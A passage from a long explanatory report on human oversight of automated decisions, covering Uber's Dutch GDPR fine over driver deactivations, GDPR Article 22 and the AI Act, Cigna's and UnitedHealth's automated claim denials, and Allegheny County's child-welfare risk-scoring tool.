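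| Permanent deactivation of four drivers for alleged fraud | Two employees, according to Uber | Uber could not show that they made a real difference, except for the driver it had interviewed |

The temporary and permanent fraud decisions were probably two steps in one process, in which software suspended the driver and employees then decided whether to close the account. Better reviewers in Krakow would therefore not have solved the problem the regulator identified, because drivers had already lost income before the reviewers saw their cases.

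Uber told Reuters that it strongly disagreed with the decision and that the fine was disproportionate. It said its policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also said few people were affected, since it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

That figure covers one year out of roughly four and leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud. The regulator has not published its own total, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026), so outsiders can't calculate the fine per driver. The amount depends partly on the company's size. The legal maximum is 4% of worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025, so the most it could have been fined was €1.78 billion, and the actual fine was a little under half of that. The fine also covers a second breach,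 Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about the automated decisions. The regulator did not divide the sum between the two breaches in its announcement.

The fine is not final. ABC Color's *Países Bajos multa a Uber con 825 millones por violar los derechos* (2026) reports that Uber told the regulator it would appeal, and that the fines of 2023 and 2024 were also still before the courts in August 2026. PPC Land reports that Uber has filed the new appeal, and cites a May 2026 analysis that found companies had overturned or were contesting close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines that European privacy regulators had announced.

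### What Article 22 requires

Both cases depend on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this right as a prohibition, so it applies even if a driver has not objected. The law professor Zwenne (2022) points out in his lecture slides that the article does not ban profiling. Uber may calculate a fraud score for every driver, but it may not decide who can work based on the score alone.

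The word "decision" excludes very little, according to advice from the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024). Most disputes are about the other terms.

Under European regulators' guidelines, a company can't get around the word "solely" by paying someone to click "approve". Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, explains that the guidelines require meaningful human involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The Dutch regulator's draft guidance of 2025 also requires reviewers to use this authority when a case calls for it, so a reviewer who could overrule the software but never opens a file doesn't count.

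A legal effect is a change in someone's rights, such as the end of a contract. A similarly significant effect can be a loss of income, so even a temporary suspension qualified in Uber's case. It is harder to say when many small decisions together have a significant effect. Uber's system avoids matching drivers with passengers who once gave them a one-star rating, and the district court ruled in 2021 that automated ride allocation did not affect drivers enough to qualify, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. The appeal court took a broader view of pay in 2023, reasoning that the software sets a price for every trip and that these prices together determine what a driver can earn.

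The Dutch foundation Stichting WIE International is now trying to build on this. In *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of its writ, it claims that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation break Article 22 in seven countries. Consultants it hired estimate that 48% of the Dutch drivers in their data came to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year, but these are a claimant's preliminary figures. If the foundation wins on Article 22, Uber will need one of the article's exceptions or a different way of setting prices, because people could not approve the price of every taxi ride in Europe quickly enough for waiting passengers.

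A company may fully automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must also include suitable safeguards. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, need explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

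Uber could hardly rely on consent, because a driver who has to agree in order to work has little real choice. It might argue that immediate suspension is necessary for its contracts with drivers. This is plausible if someone is picking up passengers with a stolen driver's account, because an hour's delay could be dangerous. The argument is much less plausible for low ratings, which build up over many trips, so there is plenty of time for someone to read the comments.

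A company can therefore comply in two ways. It can have a competent person decide before the account is blocked, which takes the decision outside Article 22, or it can automate the decision under an exception and offer human intervention afterwards. The second way protects only people who ask for human intervention, and the Dutch regulator found in 2026 that nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to it.

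Real human review can also weaken a driver's claim to information, because the Amsterdam appeal court held that the GDPR's right to an explanation of the software's logic applies only to fully automated decisions. Under that ruling, the driver whom Uber interviewed had a weaker claim than the three whom it had ignored. Metikoš criticises the ruling because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes, and prefers the Austrian regulator's broader reading.

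### When a credit score is the decision

Uber both calculated its drivers' fraud risk and closed their accounts. In lending, one company often calculates a credit score and another decides whether to lend. A lender refused a woman's loan application after SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency, gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. It gave her only general information and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision about her.

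In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing such a score is an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the lender could avoid the law by pointing to an employee who signed the refusal, and SCHUFA could avoid it by saying that it had only supplied a number. The applicant would also have nobody to explain the score, since the lender did not know the formula.

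The court did not set a percentage for "draws strongly". If 200 applicants score below a bank's usual limit and its staff refuse 198 of them, the score effectively determines the outcome, even when a person reads every application. If the staff instead accept 60 of the 200 after looking at their income and savings, the agency has a much better argument that the bank made the decisions. But the agency may not know how its customers use the score, so it has a reason to ask them.

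The SCHUFA ruling can apply outside credit too, for example to a firm that sells fraud scores to delivery platforms. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, rightly argues that a company remains responsible for its decisions about people even when it buys the software from a supplier, but after SCHUFA the supplier may be responsible as well. Regulators have continued to act on credit checks. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated checks on customers before visiting their homes.

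### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses the problem through software design. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those that evaluate people's creditworthiness, monitor workers' performance or help decide whether to dismiss them. An AI system that deactivates drivers would very probably be classified as high-risk.

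As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse the output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. Under the article, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a database, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

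Baum and Laux point out that the two laws require humans in different roles. Lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring that no decision be made without a person, whereas Article 14 requires someone who can correct the system. Uber has to satisfy both laws. If an Uber supervisor watched suspensions appear on a screen and could cancel any of them, that might be enough oversight under Article 14. But a suspension that took effect before the supervisor had looked at it would still be solely automated under Article 22, and Uber would need an exception.

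Article 14 alone also can't guarantee that anyone uses the controls, because a developer can supply a good override button to a company that gives its staff only 20 seconds per case. Another article therefore requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The European Commission has tested in an experiment whether such overseers prevent bad decisions.

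These duties did not yet apply to high-risk systems in late 2026. They were due to start in August 2026 for most uses on the Act's list, including employment and credit, but the EU postponed them that year to 2 December 2027. For AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery, they now start on 2 August 2028. Article 22 has applied since 2018, so it is the main rule in force for now.

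### Britain's new test and the proposals in Brussels

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the rules in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. The test resembles the Amsterdam court's approach, and a reviewer's signature on whatever the software proposes should not count as meaningful involvement in the UK either.

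The consequences of failing are milder, however. A British company no longer needs one of the three exceptions to automate a significant decision, unless the decision is based on sensitive data. It needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data, and it must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. If software suspends a London driver over the closed bridge, the driver can still explain what happened, but may lose a few days' income first. James Farrar of Worker Info Exchange, which supported the Amsterdam lawsuit, warned in 2023 that an earlier British bill would strip workers of the protections they had just used in court.

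The EU may move in a similar direction. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. This would have removed one of the main objections to automating the low-rating deactivations, but Uber would still have had to inform drivers and give them access to a person. As of August 2026 the proposal had not been adopted.

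The EU has already adopted a stricter rule for people who work through apps. Its 2024 directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, with no exception for brief suspensions. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. While the directive was still a draft, ADCU warned that it would be a "paper tiger" unless governments enforced it, and Uber's 146 days of penalties suggest this worry was reasonable.

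## Health insurers' claim denials signed in bulk

Uber could not show the Amsterdam court what its reviewers in Krakow did with a driver's case, but Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, recorded how fast its reviewers worked. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputes the figure. Another insurer, UnitedHealth, faces a lawsuit over software that predicts how long patients will need nursing care. Both companies had promised their customers that medical staff would make the decisions.

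### From a billing code to a signature

Laws and regulations in many US states require a doctor employed by the insurer, known as a medical director, to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Normally a nurse screens the claim first, and the medical director then examines the patient's records and the insurer's coverage policy. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial this way can cost a few hundred dollars. Many routine tests cost no more than that, so Cigna used to pay for them without reviewing the claims.

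A system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", let Cigna deny claims with little effort. After treating a patient, a doctor sends Cigna a bill with a code for the procedure and a code for the diagnosis. Software checks whether Cigna's policy accepts that combination. If it does, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the claim goes to a medical director in a batch of no more than 50 claims, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. The medical director signs the denials electronically. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, adding that 50 claims took ten seconds.

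One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor suspected that his bone pain came from a lack of vitamin D. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although one would have been hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

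A 2014 Cigna presentation helps explain why nobody opened the files. The company was considering adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and to save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If a proper review costs a few hundred dollars, the plan would have saved money only if doctors did not properly review the claims.

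### What 1.2 seconds allows

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims would take one doctor 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of full-time work. At two minutes each, which is still quick, they would take 10,000 hours and keep about 30 doctors busy for the full two months.

With an average of 1.2 seconds per file, the doctors can have spent two minutes or more on at most about 1% of the patients, even if they spent no time on the rest. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about two years' work at two minutes each.

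In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides of a lawsuit set out their positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second average inaccurate but gives no other figure. Even ten times that, 12 seconds, would be too short to open a patient's file and understand it.

### Cigna's account and the lawsuit

Cigna describes PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster. It says the process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. The patient has already had the treatment, and a doctor in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a denied claim. The treating doctor can resubmit the claim with a different code or appeal. Cigna (2023) added in a press release that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims.

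These figures are compatible with ProPublica's. If 300,000 denials were the other 6%, the software checked about five million claims in those two months. But paying some claims quickly doesn't show how carefully doctors considered the ones they denied.

Cigna told the court that its medical directors see the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information" before they sign. Its best argument is that they rarely need more. If a policy covers chemical peels only for certain diagnoses, a doctor who reads the whole file will usually reach the same answer as the software. That may well be true, but then the signature adds nothing, and Cigna could tell the treating doctor that the codes don't match. Instead, van Terheyden received a letter that carried a doctor's name and made a medical judgement about him. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the team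 behind the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Cigna argued that it had kept its promise of a decision by a medical director, because medical directors use the system. The judge rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He disagreed that an algorithm may make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At that stage he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so he ruled on what the promise means, not on what Cigna's doctors did. He also dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits. Cigna says this was because they could not point to anything in their plans that covered the tests.

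On 30 October 2026, the patients asked to sue on behalf of three million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). Both sides proposed in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna respond in January 2027. The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027.

### nH Predict and the length of a stay

PxDx denials leave someone with a bill for treatment already given. In the UnitedHealth case, the patients say they lost care they still needed. They had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the public health insurance that mainly covers people over 65. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, UnitedHealth paid for about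 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The software, nH Predict, belongs to UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with about six million earlier ones to estimate how many days of care the patient will need. The lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth relied on these estimates instead of doctors' judgement when it stopped paying for care. HEALTH CARE un-covered also reports that, according to internal documents, naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

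For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours, so the target is plausible only as an average over many patients. Even an average puts pressure on individual decisions, because if one patient stays five days longer than predicted, other patients have to leave a combined five days earlier than predicted.

UnitedHealth denies that the software decides anything. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* said it is a guide to what help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. The company told The Spokesman-Review's *UnitedHealth's $3 billion AI push has bots calling doctors* (2026) that the software doesn't dictate how long patients can stay. Both statements could be formally true even if staff treated the prediction as a deadline, so the target matters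 a great deal to the case.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a US Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using the contractor naviHealth and the nH Predict software in 2019. This fits the allegation, but the contractor and the software were introduced together, so the rise can't show which of them caused it.

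The same order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and how naviHealth evaluated and paid its staff. UnitedHealth must also hand over what its internal AI review board wrote about the software. Interviews with people who work with such boards have shown little about whether the boards are effective, so these records could be unusually informative if they become public.

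The patients' remaining claim is that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies any liability. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until 31 December to ask for a class action and scheduled the case to be ready for trial by December 2027. These dates may be pushed back, because on 1 September the judge told both sides to propose extensions, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

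### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

The lawsuit over nH Predict alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Many reports give the 90% as nH Predict's error rate, but it covers only the denials that patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, the alleged figures would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The error rate could then be anywhere from 0.18%, if the other 99,800 denials were all correct, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong.

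People who appeal are more likely than other patients whose claims are denied to have a strong case, a doctor who will write a letter or a relative with time to fill in forms, so their success rate probably exaggerates the share of bad denials. But a confused or very ill patient may not appeal even an obvious mistake. A reversal also doesn't prove that the reviewer misjudged the file, since the appeal may include records the reviewer never had. And an insurer can uphold a bad denial, as Cigna did in van Terheyden's first appeal.

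The share of all denials that the insurer reversed is a more solid figure. It is the share of denials that people appeal multiplied by the share of appeals that succeed. The table shows it for the lawsuit's allegation and for two sets of Medicare Advantage figures, one from HEALTH CARE un-covered and the other from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. The Inspector General's report examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024.

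| Denials | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% |
| All Medicare Advantage requests, 2023 | 12% | Over 80% | About 10% |
| Nursing facility admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Insurers therefore reversed at least one in six of their refusals to admit someone to a nursing facility, and some patients who didn't appeal may also have been refused wrongly. This is a bad result for a process meant to catch mistakes before they reach the patient. NaviHealth handled half of the admission requests, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials that were appealed. These figures cover only admissions, so they don't show how often stays like Lokken's were wrongly cut short.

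Medicare Advantage insurers reverse a much smaller share of appealed denials for other services. The American Hospital Association reports rates of 36% for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. Selective appeals alone are therefore unlikely to explain the 95% reversal rate. To find its actual error rate, an insurer would have to ask independent doctors to review a random sample of its denials, including those nobody appealed.

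### How a review becomes a formality

Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. This gave them a reason not to open files, so Cigna didn't need to forbid it. At 1.2 seconds per claim, a doctor clears 3,000 an hour, while one who reads each file for two minutes clears 30. Cigna says its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. That may be true of their pay, but a careful doctor would still have looked a hundred times slower than the others on the scorecard.

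Signing in batches made agreement even easier, because one action approved 50 denials, while a doctor who doubted one presumably had to pick it out and look into it. Doctors also saw little on the screen that could raise doubts. Former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender. Automation bias means overlooking evidence, and these doctors mostly had none to overlook, so it is not the main problem. At naviHealth, staff who dealt with patients could see evidence against a prediction, but acting on it might have put them over the target.

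The person who signs can still get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, even if they had little control, and so protect the system and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Much of the criticism fell on the pilots, although the autopilot had suddenly disconnected and they had little practice in flying the plane by hand.

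Cigna's medical directors fit this description in part. Their names were on the letters, and ProPublica published three of them with the number of claims each doctor had denied in two months, while the lawyers who had approved the system remained anonymous. Cigna also relied on the signatures in court as proof that doctors made the decisions. But unlike a pilot in a falling plane, the doctors had months to notice what they were signing, and they could have refused, though perhaps at some risk to their jobs. The patients have sued the company and not the doctors, so the doctors have at least not taken the legal blame.

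### Laws that require a clinician's decision

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits an insurer's AI from denying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician who is competent in the medical issue must decide. If an insurer uses AI in its reviews, the software must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only data about groups, and regulators can inspect it. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, exercise independent judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

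Requiring a clinician to make denials is not enough, because California already did that while PxDx was in use. The older law allowed only a licensed physician or a competent health professional to deny a request on medical grounds, and Cigna's medical directors were licensed physicians. The judge in the Cigna case thought that a 1.2-second review, if the allegation is true, could not satisfy even that law. Cigna had still used the system for more than a decade, and only leaked documents showed how fast the doctors worked.

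Arizona's wording addresses the problem more directly, since nobody can individually review 50 claims with one click. But a doctor could click 50 times in a minute and say they used independent judgement each time. Neither law sets a minimum time or a maximum caseload, or stops an insurer from ranking its doctors by speed. To enforce either law, a regulator would need logs of which files the doctors opened and for how long.

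The state laws also leave out many patients. Federal law largely keeps states from regulating Medicare Advantage coverage, so California's rule against relying only on group data would not have helped someone in Lokken's position. State insurance laws also generally don't apply when an employer pays its staff's medical bills itself and hires an insurer only to process claims. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) mentions a 2024 federal rule under which AI should not be the only basis for a denial. It also describes WISeR, a pilot in six states that uses AI to review requests for certain services under traditional Medicare. Licensed clinicians make every decision to deny payment, but the digital rights group EFF alleges the denial rate is too high and has sued for records that might show how the reviews work.

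A strictly enforced duty to read the file could still change what insurers do, mainly by making denials more expensive. Cigna expected to save about $135 each time it refused a nerve test, so it would probably go back to paying for the tests if a doctor had to review every case properly. The duty would help nursing home patients less, because ending a stay a week early can save thousands of dollars, more than enough to pay a doctor to read the whole file and still follow the target.

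## Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County who overrule a risk score

The staff who answer the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, often disagree with the risk score from their software, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. They have a caller on the phone and years of family records, whereas Cigna's doctors reportedly had about a second per claim and almost nothing to read. The county has used the tool since August 2016. For more than a year it sometimes displayed the wrong score, which let researchers check whether the staff followed it.

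### From the call to the decision

When a teacher or relative calls about a child, a screener recommends whether the county should investigate the family. State law requires an investigation if the call alleges abuse, so the risk score matters mainly for reports of neglect. The screener questions the caller, searches the county's records for everyone involved, including earlier child-welfare cases, arrests and use of public services, and then runs the tool that calculates the score. A supervisor reads the report and makes the final decision.

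The first version of the tool made two predictions for each child: whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and whether the child would be in foster care within two years if it did. It converted each prediction into a score from 1 to 20, with about a twentieth of children at each score. Staff saw only the highest score that any child in the case received on either prediction. Taking the highest score pushes scores up. A score of 15 or more counts as high risk. About 30% of children would score that high on a single prediction, but 58% of the children in cases where staff had a choice were in the high-risk group.

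If any child's foster care score reaches 18, the tool marks the case as a mandatory investigation. Despite the label, a supervisor can decide not to investigate, but has to document the reasons.

### The ethics review before launch

The county commissioned two outside ethicists, Dare and Gambrill, to review the tool's design. They considered the families it would score, whom an American ethics committee might never have discussed, and approved the tool in *Ethical Analysis* (2017). They argued mainly that screeners already made these decisions with their own errors and prejudices, so the county should compare the tool with existing practice rather than with perfection. They also thought it important that the tool would score families only after someone had called, instead of scoring every newborn.

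They recommended that experienced staff remain free to use their own judgement, understand that the tool would misclassify some families, and be trained to avoid confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only what fits an existing belief. They also recommended that the county restrict access to the scores, keep monitoring the tool, and not use it to justify cutting resources.

Their answer on race was weaker. They accepted that the county's data might reflect past bias against Black families. They worried less about this than they would in policing because a high score leads to a visit meant to help, though a parent who could lose a child may not see it that way.

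Allegheny County's Department of Human Services reported in its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017) that it had given staff three hours of training and hired two outside evaluators. It also adopted an official policy that the score should never override a worker's clinical judgement.

The training does not seem to have lasted. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in 2021, and found that most knew very little about how the tool worked or what data it used. This was partly because the tool's designers and administrators withheld details, fearing that staff would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. The screeners taught themselves by betting on the next score or running the tool with and without a particular relative.

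### A fault that displayed the wrong scores

Until late 2017, some of the tool's database searches returned zero when the real number was higher. A family with three earlier investigations could therefore get a score as if it had none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 cases where staff had a choice and compared them with the scores staff had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

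The fault let researchers see how staff responded to false scores about real children, which they could hardly have shown staff on purpose. Suppose staff see a score of 13 for two families, but the second should have had 18. Staff who rely on the score alone will investigate families like the first and families like the second equally often. If they investigate families like the second more often, they must be using other information.

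Staff were more likely to investigate a case when the fault had made its displayed score too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. Even when the fault had lowered the foster care score by more than 12 points, staff were as likely to investigate a case that should have been marked mandatory as one that was marked mandatory.

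Screeners were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the cases the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. For most displayed scores, an overestimate made little visible difference to their decisions.

The staff took some account of the tool. After its launch, they investigated 71% of the cases that should have been marked mandatory, up from 58% of similar cases before, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

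The fault did not occur at random, so it was an imperfect experiment. In a follow-up with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found that they could partly predict the errors from the features of a case. Families with a lot of history had more for the fault to erase, and were probably at higher risk anyway. So the staff may never have noticed that a score was wrong, and may just have read the file and reached their own conclusion, which protects a child equally well.

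Later outcomes suggest that the screeners' conclusions were often sound. When staff investigated a case with a displayed score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher, the county offered services to the family more than half the time, compared with 15% for other cases in that range. A different caseworker carries out the investigation, so this isn't just the screener's opinion repeated.

Fogliato and colleagues also found a hint of automation bias. A mistaken mandatory mark was associated with about 2.4 times the odds of an investigation, and the cases that staff investigated were less likely to lead to services. There were only 41 such cases, so this could be chance. Automation bias is still plausible, because staff needed a supervisor's approval to disregard a mandatory mark but not a low score.

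### Black and white children, with and without the staff

The county says it never lets the tool decide alone, but critics fear that a government short of money might. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the staff's decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every case that scored 15 or more and no others. The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points under that policy, but was 9 points under the staff's decisions.

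The county then sent them corrected data, and they repeated the analysis in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table gives the corrected shares of children whose cases went to investigation.

| | Black children | White children | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool, 2015–16 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
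| Staff with the tool, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The disparity in the staff's decisions was less than half the tool's, but almost the same as before the tool existed. The staff may therefore have mostly carried on as before, rather than corrected the tool's disparity.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to the tool, because following it would have meant investigating about 59% of these children, while the staff investigated about 47%. Fogliato and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the tool's selections to the number of cases the staff chose. Following the tool would then have meant investigating 66% of cases involving a Black child and 51% of the others, compared with 62% and 53% for the staff. The tool's gap is still wider, at 15 percentage points compared with 9.

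Most of the staff Cheng and colleagues interviewed did not describe narrowing the racial gap as a goal. One supervisor called it "not the intention, just the outcome." Several said the tool gave too much weight to a family's past contact with public services. The county's data includes a parent's visits to a public clinic, for instance, but not to a private therapist. Black families have more of this contact on average, so giving it less weight narrows the gap even if nobody thinks about race. Five caseworkers did consider race, mainly by asking whether the person reporting a Black family might be prejudiced.

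In one case the researchers watched, the tool gave the maximum score of 20 to a family whose child was already in custody. The caseworker wanted to close the case, since there was little point in investigating whether the child was safe at home. In another, the score was 11, only a moderate risk, but the caseworker recommended an investigation because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, a recent truancy case and untreated dental problems.

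These interviews took place three years after the period in the table, and by then the county had changed the tool. The researchers also showed staff the racial figures before asking how they kept decisions fair, which may have encouraged some staff to find an explanation afterwards.

### Were the staff right?

A smaller racial gap isn't necessarily better. Black children in the county may be in danger more often, for example because more of them are poor, and staff could narrow the gap by missing some of the Black children who are in danger.

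In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the staff for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the staff were right more often, at 50.4% compared with 48.4% for the tool. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

Both look little better than chance, largely because of how accuracy is measured. An investigation counts as correct only if the child enters foster care within two years or someone reports the child again within two months. If an investigator finds an empty fridge and arranges help, and the child stays safely at home, the investigation counts as a mistake. Turning a case away counts as correct if nobody calls again, even if someone is hurting the child.

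Better statistics can't fully solve this, because the county doesn't know what it would have found in the cases it didn't investigate. The decision to investigate also affects the outcome, since a child rarely enters foster care unless the county gets involved. Staff object that they are judging whether a child is safe now, not where the child will live in two years. That objection to the measure is fair, but it also means nobody has shown how well staff judge immediate safety.

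Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, dismiss comparing staff with the tool alone as "purely theoretical". They instead compare staff who had the tool with staff who did not, using data from 2010 to 2020. They find that the tool narrowed the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 points, from about 11, and roughly halved the gap in how often children were removed from home within three months. Two of the three authors helped build the tool and so have an interest in the result, but their comparison is more useful to a county deciding whether to keep the tool. The earlier studies, which covered a shorter period, found little or no narrowing.

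Although the tool has a wide racial gap of its own, it could narrow the gap in the staff's decisions if it made them look again at high-risk white children whom they used to pass over. Rittenhouse and colleagues find the effect mainly among high-risk cases. In the data of De-Arteaga and colleagues, investigations of the highest-risk cases rose slightly more for white children than for Black children after the tool's launch.

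*Better Together?* (2025) reports that in an experiment at another agency, giving workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. But only 4% of the children in that agency's cases were Black, so the result may not apply to Allegheny County, where over half of reports involve a Black child.

### Why these screeners could disagree

The most important reason is probably that the screeners have information the tool lacks. They can ask a caller what happened and whether the caller is an ex-husband in a custody dispute. They can also open the original records, which were still correct when the tool was reading zeros.

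Screeners also make a recommendation before they run the tool, according to Cheng and colleagues. This order should make it harder for the score to influence how they read the file. Supervisors have some time to consider each decision too. The two whom Kawakami and colleagues observed made 14 decisions in an hour and a half, or about six minutes each.

Staff have real discretion to disagree with the tool. They went against about a third of the mandatory marks in the first 17 months, which they could hardly have done if managers had treated every disagreement as an error. This discretion had limits, since Kawakami and colleagues found that staff felt some pressure from the organisation over how they used the tool.

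Finally, many of the staff had learned to judge cases without a score. This advantage may not last, because by 2021 four of the nine screeners interviewed had never done the job without the tool, and someone who has always seen a score may be slower to doubt it.

All these explanations are plausible, but no study has changed one condition at a time to see which matters. They might also explain why the staff did better than people in many laboratory experiments, who often oversee an algorithm with no more information than it has. Staff outside this county are also willing to disagree with scores. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored middling scores, paid attention to extreme ones and seldom changed a decision to match. Staff who respond this way are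 hard to mislead with a bad score, but they also get little help from accurate ones.

### The tool since 2018

In November 2018 the county introduced a second version of the tool. It no longer predicts whether someone will report a child again, which was a poor sign of danger because feuding parents can report each other repeatedly. It also stopped using data on public benefits and now takes some account of the type of allegation. The county added a low-risk mark too, which makes closing the case the default unless a supervisor disagrees. If mandatory marks do encourage automation bias, this one could be more dangerous, because nobody visits a child whose case is closed.

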